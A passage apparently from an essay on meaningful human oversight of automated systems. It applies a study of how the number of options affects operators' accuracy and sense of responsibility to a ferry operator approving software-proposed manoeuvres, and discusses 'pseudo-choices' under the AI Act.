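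People with two, four or six options did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. Removing bad options therefore did not weaken the sense of responsibility as long as some choice remained, but it improved decisions only when no real choice was left. This raises the question of what the person contributed to the decision. The study measured feelings after a simulated crash, and a court or an employer could still blame an operator who felt little responsibility.

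The ferry operator's position resembles the one-option condition, because the software proposes a single turn and she can approve or refuse it. Participants refused in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Refusing is a real choice for the operator only if the ferry then slows down or holds a safe course while she works out what to do.

A company could make its operators look more responsible by showing them a second manoeuvre that no sensible operator would choose. Faas, Uth and colleagues argue that such a "pseudo-choice" should not satisfy the AI Act. A second manoeuvre would be worth adding if it were safe, such as slowing down to let the tug and barge pass, and the operator had time to compare it with the first.
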